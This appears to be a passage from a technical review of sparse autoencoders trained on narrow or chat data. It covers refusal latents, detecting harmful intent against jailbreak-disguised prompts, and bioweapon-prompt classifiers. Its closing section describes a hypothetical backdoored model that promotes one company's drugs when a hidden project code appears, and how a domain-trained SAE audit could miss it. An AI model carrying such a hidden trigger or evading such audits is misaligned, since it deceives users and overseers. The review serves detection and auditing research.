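The shares in the third column refer to the latents chosen with the chat model. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would reconstruct less than 3% on average. The latents therefore contain information about refusal. Only 5 of these 64 latents were also among the 64 chosen with the base model, which fits the claim that finetuning changes when features activate. In steering tests, the combined direction from the chat-model selection affected refusal much more than the one from the base-model selection.

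These results are consistent with the ones from Qwen. Galichin and colleagues show that a web-trained SAE has some latents related to refusal, but the refusal direction is spread across them, much as it was in the Pile SAE. The Qwen experiment also supports feature drift, because an SAE trained on the base model with chat data learned good refusal latents. The base model apparently already represents something close to a harmful request, but web text rarely activates it.

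The numbers aren't directly comparable. Galichin and colleagues didn't allow negative weights, so latents for harmless requests couldn't contribute. They also trained SAEs on chat data for their reconstruction tests but didn't try those SAEs on the refusal direction. Doing so would have shown whether chat text helps as much with a larger model and a wider SAE.

Refusal may be one feature or a combination of several. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE trained on general text to break a refusal direction into latents for hedging, official language, politeness and apology. However, that direction compares refusals with wrong answers, not harmful requests with harmless ones. If several features nearly always occur together at the end of harmful requests, an SAE trained on chats may merge them into one latent. That would be convenient for monitoring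 but could hide what causes the model to refuse.

Many public SAEs are for base models, so it matters in practice whether SAEs transfer between models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, uses the base version of six of them. Anyone who applies those SAEs to the chat versions is assuming that they transfer, and the results above suggest checking which text the SAEs were trained on as well as which model.

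### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Chat-trained SAEs can describe refusal more sparsely without helping with a practical task. Smith and colleagues tested whether they help in 2025 by using latents to detect harmful intent in prompts to the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They compared the latents with a linear probe trained on the same prompts.

They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful-sounding text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included new kinds of disguise.

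The original Gemma Scope SAEs did badly, and the researchers suspected the lack of real conversations in their training text. They tried several remedies:

- training new SAEs from scratch on chats alone
- finetuning the existing SAEs on chats, starting from either the base-model or the chat-model version
- starting the finetuning from an earlier point in the original training, so that the total number of training steps stayed the same
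- adding the prompts used to train the probes to the finetuning data.

All of these, including the SAEs trained from scratch, detected harmful intent about equally well. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend the option that needs the least compute, which is to take an SAE trained on pretraining text and finetune it on a modest amount of chat data. This is some of the best evidence on whether training from scratch is worth the extra compute, although the researchers warn that noise in their setup could have hidden small differences.

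They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse, and finetuning the SAE on chats closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Probes that combined around 20 latents could fit the training prompts but were still clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

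Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see how much relevant information was missing. On unfamiliar prompts, probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, and probes on a finetuned SAE's reconstructions scored 0.039 lower. Finetuning reduced this loss by only about a fifth. It seems to have helped more by concentrating the information in fewer latents than by preserving more of it.

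The SAEs failed at this task, although the researchers had expected a few interpretable latents to be less sensitive than a linear probe to accidental patterns in the training prompts. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts poorly. They can't tell from their results which explanation is right, and only the second would give much reason to look for better training text.

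The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs. The researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental patterns, such as the questions in the harmless set. Without this cleaning, the probe might have learned those patterns and done worse on new prompts.

After this study and similar results from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but didn't abandon SAEs. The chat SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* follow much the same recipe that Smith and colleagues recommended.

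### Anthropic's classifiers for biology prompts

Anthropic had reported more encouraging results in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. Some used SAE latents and others the original activations. The SAEs came from an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers oversampled synthetic biology text in the SAEs' training data.

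Oversampling improved the results of classifiers that used latents on every test set except one called "human". People presumably wrote the prompts in that set, while the other test sets were synthetic, like the extra biology text. The SAE may therefore have learned patterns specific to machine-written biology prompts in addition to learning more about biology. The result on the human set matters most for a classifier that will receive prompts from real users.

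Latents had their clearest advantage on a test set that the researchers had translated into several languages and encodings. A classifier using latents from an SAE trained on a mix that was 90% biology text had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier using activations. The researchers don't report the same figure for an SAE trained without the extra biology text, so it is unclear how much oversampling contributed to this lead.

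Data format also mattered. If the language model was trained on conversations with tags marking the human and the assistant, the SAE and the classifier needed text with the same tags. Adding tags to the classifier's data improved its results even before oversampling. Some of the benefit researchers attribute to domain data could therefore come from matching the format, which takes much less effort than collecting new text.

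The classifiers' performance also depended on how the researchers combined information from different tokens. Taking each latent's highest value in the prompt helped the latent-based classifier beat the activation-based one on every synthetic test set. Using only the last token worked better on the human set. Bricken and colleagues suggest that taking the highest values may encourage overfitting, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

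They also trained a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it performed about as well as the classifiers trained on latents or activations, so the error still contained plenty of information about harmful prompts. This may be because the sparsity penalty makes latent values too small, which leaves traces of known features in the error. The researchers present all of these results as preliminary and recommend considering a classifier on the original activations when accuracy matters most.

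### A wider comparison with probes

Both of these studies concern a single kind of harmful prompt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

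They tested whether someone who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier would gain anything by adding one based on SAE latents. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. This avoids giving SAEs credit for lucky results on the test set. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

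Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no consistent advantage when training data was scarce or unreliable, where they might be expected to help more. The tests included training sets with as few as two examples, with very uneven numbers of positive and negative examples, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAEs also often did worse than an ordinary linear probe when the test prompts differed in style or language from the training prompts.

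For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic found the opposite with translated biology prompts, so latents can't be relied on to generalise across languages. Gemma Scope was trained mostly on English text, which may have contributed to the failure in French.

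Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic had found an advantage. When classifiers used only the last token, SAEs beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value across the prompt raised this to 19.6%. But when the ordinary methods included a probe that learned which tokens to focus on, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. Much of the SAEs' apparent benefit had come from using more tokens. The researchers used only 60 tasks for this comparison, so these percentages reflect few wins.

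All the SAEs in this study were trained on general text, so the study doesn't show whether domain training would have changed the results. It does show that linear probes are a strong alternative. A chat-trained SAE can represent refusal much better than a general one and still be less useful than a linear probe to someone with labelled examples.

### Concepts without labels

Supporters of SAEs can reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on a concept the researcher already knows from discovering one the researcher couldn't have specified. Probes suit the first task, while an SAE can help with the second because it lists candidate concepts without needing labels.

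Movva and colleagues used an SAE to generate hypotheses about which news headlines attract more readers. They trained it on numerical representations of the headlines, found latents that predict engagement, and had a language model describe those latents. The descriptions serve as hypotheses, such as that headlines about a particular subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other automated methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

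Peng and colleagues also point out that a latent doesn't have to be reliable to be useful for discovery. If a latent fires on only some headlines about protests, it can still suggest that protests matter. Researchers can then label all the protest headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. In a monitoring system, by contrast, every harmful prompt on which the latent doesn't fire is a missed detection.

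The evidence from dataset cleaning is mixed. Smith and colleagues doubt that linear probes alone would have revealed the problem with questions. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, but they could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on the Pile and looking at where it responded most strongly. Simple methods can therefore also find some unexpected patterns, at least when researchers already have two labelled groups to compare.

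Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may consider known concepts more important. Refusal is a known concept, and anyone with the harmful and harmless requests needed to test an SAE can already calculate the refusal direction without one. The refusal experiment is more useful as a check on whether SAEs can discover concepts. It shows that an SAE trained on chats can learn a latent for harmful requests without labels, while an SAE of the same size trained on web text may not.

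For discovery, the right training text depends on what the researcher wants to study. Training an SAE only on headlines is a natural choice for learning about headlines. Chat logs are a reasonable choice for learning how a model responds to its users, but they contain only the kinds of requests people have already made.

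## What narrow training loses

Full finetuning on one domain made a general SAE much worse on other text, and the chat and Pile SAEs for Qwen each did worse on the other's text. Reconstruction scores like these don't always reveal other problems with narrow training, such as latents that represent odd combinations of concepts or change meaning on other text. Researchers have measured some of these problems in SAEs trained on narrow data, but others are inferences from general SAEs or from the training objective.

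### Spare latents and combinations of concepts

An SAE for a narrow subject can have many more latents than the subject has concepts. Suppose every training sentence describes an injury by naming one of ten bones, one of five kinds of injury, and the left or right side. Each of these 17 concepts adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the vectors are perpendicular. All the dictionaries in this table reconstruct the activations perfectly:

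| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active latents | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| One per pair of bone and injury, plus one per side | 52 | 2 | 2.41 |
| One per full combination | 100 | 1 | 1.73 |

The ReLU version's sparsity penalty is proportional to the last column, so learning full combinations cuts it by 42%. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but learning combinations still leaves more of its k active latents free for other features. On broad text, the 83 extra latents would usually reduce the loss more by representing other subjects, but they have few better uses when the text is only about injuries.

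This is an extreme form of feature splitting. The last dictionary has ten latents that each respond to one kind of femur injury on one side, and none for the femur in general. Someone who found one of the ten and labelled it "femur" would miss the other nine.

Feature absorption similarly lowers the penalty. Suppose a set of exam questions mentions the femur only when it is broken. If the femur latent's direction also includes the fracture vector, the fracture latent can stay off for every broken femur. One latent with a value of 1.41 then replaces two whose values total 2. Broad text also mentions the femur in articles on anatomy and archaeology, where a latent that always added "fracture" would cause errors. Narrow text leaves out such cases, so it may make absorption more likely.

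One of the researchers who trained the Qwen SAEs on chats guessed that very narrow data would cause an inconvenient amount of splitting, because the SAE could use its spare capacity for niche combinations. If so, using fewer latents is an obvious remedy.

The best measurements of both faults come from general SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for latents in Gemma Scope that represent a word's first letter. It trained classifiers limited to k latents, and counted a letter as split if allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than a set threshold. The score rose sharply for L when the classifier went from one latent to two, but barely changed for N. Splitting and absorption were both more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more common in wider ones.

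These results fit the injury example, since a wider SAE has more latents for each concept. But they also show that broad training doesn't prevent either fault. O'Neill and colleagues go further and claim that domain training reduces both, but this is untested. The amount of data is probably not the main cause, since in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than one trained on 500 million. All of that text came from the same broad web corpus, so the result doesn't show what happens when the training data covers fewer subjects.

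To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train broad and medical SAEs on the same model, each at full width and one-tenth width, with equal L0 and equal numbers of tokens. They could then measure absorption by testing how often a latent for a general term such as "fracture" fails to activate on specific cases in new medical text. If spare latents cause absorption, the full-width medical SAE should have the most, and the narrower medical SAE should have less. If O'Neill and colleagues are right, the medical SAEs should have less absorption than the broad ones at both widths.

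### SAEs trained on one kind of sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares full-distribution SAEs trained on OpenWebText with task SAEs trained only on sentences like the one about Mary and John, some of the narrowest training data in any SAE study. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete these sentences. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and the rest help copy the remaining name to the output.

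The earlier research also suggests which features an SAE should find. Each sentence has an indirect object (IO, here Mary), a subject (S, here John), and an order in which the two names first appear (Pos). Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a supervised dictionary. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They reconstruct an activation **x** by adding the vectors for its three attributes to the overall average:

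$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{S}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{Pos}},\qquad \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO=Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid\text{IO=Mary}]-\bar{\mathbf{x}}$$

This dictionary served as a reference for what a good SAE could achieve, without requiring the SAE to learn the same vectors.

The first test checks whether the reconstructions contain the information the model needs for the task. GPT-2 small normally gives the correct name a score about 3.3 higher than the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of groups of heads with reconstructions and measured how much of this gap survived. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the average activation and the SAE's error, which should make the gap disappear. Task SAEs did well on both versions, while full-distribution SAEs did badly.

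The second test checks whether changing a few latents can edit one attribute. To change Mary to Alice, for example, researchers remove some active latents and add others. The edit succeeds if the model then makes the same prediction as it would with activations from a real sentence about Alice. With one latent removed and one added, the best task SAEs did nearly as well as the supervised dictionary. Full-distribution SAEs needed many more changes to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes failed even with 32 changes.

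An SAE could pass this test too easily if it had a latent for each of the about 93,000 possible combinations of IO, S and Pos in the sentences. It could then make any edit by swapping one latent for another, but that would replace the whole reconstruction instead of editing one attribute. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The third test compares the sentences on which a latent fires with descriptions such as "the indirect object is Mary". Both kinds of SAE had many latents that matched a description well, and these were qualitatively similar. However, editing with the best-matching latents worked much better in the task SAEs. A full-distribution SAE can therefore contain recognisable latents for a task that give little control over how the model performs it.

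The comparison favours narrow data, but the SAEs differed in other ways. The table describes the main ReLU SAEs:

| | Task SAEs | Full-distribution SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 sentences, repeated many times | 250 million activations from web text |
| Width | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Choice of sparsity penalty | Four values tried at every site | One value, changed where results were poor |
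| Typical L0 | Below 25 on task sentences | 2–12 on web text |
| Prediction quality recovered, compared with average activations | Usually over 80% of the gap between names | Usually 40–90% of the loss on web text |
| Dead or almost dead latents | Not stated | 20–90% |

The last two rows make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the training text. The recovery figures measure different things on different sentences, and a full-distribution SAE with 90% of its latents dead or nearly dead has only about 800 useful ones. The best edits also came from newer designs, Gated and TopK, which Makelov and colleagues used only for the task SAEs in this comparison. But the older design may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller experiment on another task, they trained TopK SAEs on all of a small model's training text, and changing up to eight latents still had less effect than editing with the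 supervised dictionary.

### What the task SAEs missed

The task SAEs, which were trained on restricted data, also showed splitting. Pos has only two values, but at one attention head the SAEs regularly divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order, and the sets mostly didn't overlap or have a clear meaning. SAEs trained from different random starting weights, or on different samples of sentences, split Pos more similarly than chance would predict, so overfitting to one training run doesn't fully explain the splitting.

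Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They generated points around two centres in 100 dimensions, so an intuitive dictionary would have one latent for each centre. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly chosen latents had a lower training loss than this two-latent dictionary at every sparsity penalty tested, probably because the extra latents can also reconstruct some of the random variation around each centre. More data wouldn't remove this advantage. A medical SAE with many spare latents might similarly split a diagnosis into several latents based on wording.

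At the same head, the task SAEs often failed to learn latents for the subject's name. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents, about 16 for every vector in the supervised dictionary, and tried many sparsity penalties. The best SAE had a reasonably matching latent for 85% of indirect-object names, but no SAE had a match for more than about 10% of subject names. The model used both kinds of name at this head, and both appeared in every training sentence.

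The likely cause is that the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer on average, which made them stronger features. When the researchers subtracted part of these vectors from the activations, the SAEs learned more latents for subjects. In the capacity argument, giving a latent to a stronger feature reduces the loss more, but that matters only if latents are scarce. These SAEs had plenty of latents, and some of those latents divided Pos instead. Restricting the training text to one topic therefore doesn't guarantee latents for everything the model represents about that topic.

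### Whether latents keep their meaning on other text

A latent may do more than the training sentences show. Makelov and colleagues examined one latent that fired when the indirect object's name started with E. On web text, it fired before all kinds of words starting with E, apparently helping the model repeat a word from earlier in the passage. The two roles are related, but a researcher with only the task sentences would have called it a latent for names. In the BERT study, the patterns on different datasets were often unrelated.

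Training on broad text doesn't ensure that a latent will work on new datasets either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested this with answerability, a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered. It used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. The researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, to find the single latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied those latents to other datasets and compared them with linear probes trained on the same SQuAD examples.

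*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that probes did better than SAE latents on SQuAD, but on other datasets the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probes. The SAEs were trained on broad text, but the search for a latent used only SQuAD, where a latent can score well by responding to something specific to the passages. Using several datasets to choose latents might help. The study doesn't include an SAE trained only on questions, so it can't show whether narrow training would make generalization worse.

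In *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search engines, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) did use narrow training data. They trained SAEs on embeddings, which represent a whole question or passage as one vector. Their training corpus, CURE, consists mostly of academic medical texts. They added a second term to the loss that makes the SAE's latent values similar for a question and the passages that answer it. The table gives some results for Google's Gemini embeddings, on a search-quality scale where 100 is perfect. MIRIAD also contains academic literature, while Medical-Sciences pairs questions from online forums with web pages.

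| Representation | CURE | MIRIAD | Medical-Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 52.8 | 84.9 | 52.5 |
| SAE, 64 active latents | 58.1 | 76.3 | 39.6 |
| SAE, 256 active latents | 59.9 | 80.5 | 47.9 |
| Same training without sparsity | 62.1 | 84.4 | 38.7 |

Training on CURE improved search on CURE and made it worse on the other collections. Bouchacourt and Brison report that sparsity reduced the decline on collections unlike CURE. On Medical-Sciences, the SAE with 256 active latents lost less than the version without sparsity, but the sparser SAE, with 64, lost almost as much. On another forum collection, about bioinformatics, the version without sparsity scored slightly higher than both SAEs. A network with neither sparsity nor extra dimensions often matched the SAE with 256 active latents on unfamiliar collections, so limited capacity may matter more than sparsity.

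These scores are weak evidence about ordinary SAEs, because most of the improvement on CURE came from the search term added to the loss. In a more relevant test, a language model described each latent using CURE texts, then predicted from the description whether the latent would fire on a new text. For one of the SAEs, the correlation between predictions and actual firing was 0.44 on new CURE texts and 0.23 to 0.33 on the other five collections. The descriptions still had some predictive value outside CURE, but they were less reliable, even though every collection was biomedical. Without the same test on a general SAE, it is unclear how much of that decline comes from training the SAE on CURE and how much from writing the descriptions with CURE texts.

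### How much of a domain difference is chance

If a medical SAE has a latent that a general SAE lacks, the training text may not be the reason. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

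For the small model Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared only 42% of them after training on 8 billion tokens. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the width or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the low overlap, because longer training and fewer active latents tend to increase absorption, but both raised the overlap.

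Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. If the first SAE had been trained on legal text and the second on web text, a researcher might have attributed the citation latent to the legal text. The latents that fired least often were the ones no other SAE shared, although many unshared latents fired often. Chance may therefore affect the rare concepts for which researchers use domain data.

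Small corpora add to the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data. By a strict standard, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens matched 2% of the latents of one trained on 500 million, and an SAE trained on 50 million matched 29%. O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs on 49 million tokens, so most of their latents might have been different even if both sets of SAEs had been trained on the same kind of text.

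More data would reduce only the part of the difference between medical and general SAEs that is due to chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that the latents learned from a full dataset and from a random sample of it converge as both datasets grow, provided that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one. A medical corpus is not a random sample of web text, so its best dictionary can differ even with unlimited data. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect medical and general SAEs to agree.

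*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the two sources of difference in GPT-2 small. For each latent in one SAE, it finds the most similar decoder direction in the other and counts a match if the similarity is above a threshold. This is looser than the one-to-one pairing Paulo and Belrose use, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

| What differs | Latents with a match |
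|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Starting weights, 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Starting weights, 3,072 latents | 71–83% |

All these collections except TinyStories are broad. Changing the text has a larger effect than changing the starting weights. Replacing one broad collection with another accounts for most of this effect, lowering the share of matches from about 55% to between 24% and 29%. Replacing a broad collection with TinyStories lowers it to between 6% and 15%, so narrowness accounts for perhaps another 10 to 20 percentage points. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of starting weights, and TinyStories is far simpler than a medical or legal corpus.

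A domain study could estimate the same quantities by training several SAEs on each corpus and on a second broad corpus, then attributing a latent to the domain only if it appeared in most of the domain SAEs and none of the general ones. Comparing test scores needs less caution than comparing lists of latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE that reproduced only 2% of the latents still came fairly close to the larger run on reconstruction. The chat SAE's large advantage on refusal is therefore less likely to be due to chance than the presence of any particular latent.

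### What an auditor could miss

Auditors examine a model for behaviour that its developer didn't intend or disclose. Paulo and Belrose note that many researchers hoped SAEs would list all of a model's features, which might make it possible to check that a model never lies. An SAE trained on one domain can't list them all, because its training text never activates many of them.

Suppose a hospital audits a model with an SAE trained on medical questions. The model gives good medical advice unless the prompt contains a particular project code, in which case it recommends one company's drugs. If the code never appears in the SAE's training questions, nothing in training would lead the SAE to learn a latent for it. The SAE may well have latents for drugs and companies, but their activations on ordinary questions would look normal.

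This example follows from the training objective. Nobody appears to have compared domain and general SAEs in an audit of this kind. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* found latents related to a hidden behaviour, but it put examples of that behaviour into the SAE's training text, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

A general SAE might miss the project code too. The code may be too rare on the web to get a latent, and if the developer invented it, it might not appear there at all. But a general SAE is more likely to have latents for what the model does after reading the code. Web text contains plenty of advertising, bribery and deception, and a latent for one of these might fire when the model starts promoting the drugs. The auditor would still need to run the model on a prompt that contains the code.

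If an SAE has no latent for deception, that is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, even on text like the SAE's training data. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same text and found that, on average, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Their results suggest that this share would never fall to zero, however many SAEs they added.

An SAE's reconstruction error could help identify unfamiliar inputs. A hospital could record the error on every prompt and examine those where it is unusually high, which might include prompts with the project code. Slang, foreign languages and typos would also raise the error, so staff would have to check many harmless prompts. A short code in an otherwise ordinary medical question might raise the error on only a few tokens, so averaging over the whole prompt could hide the increase.
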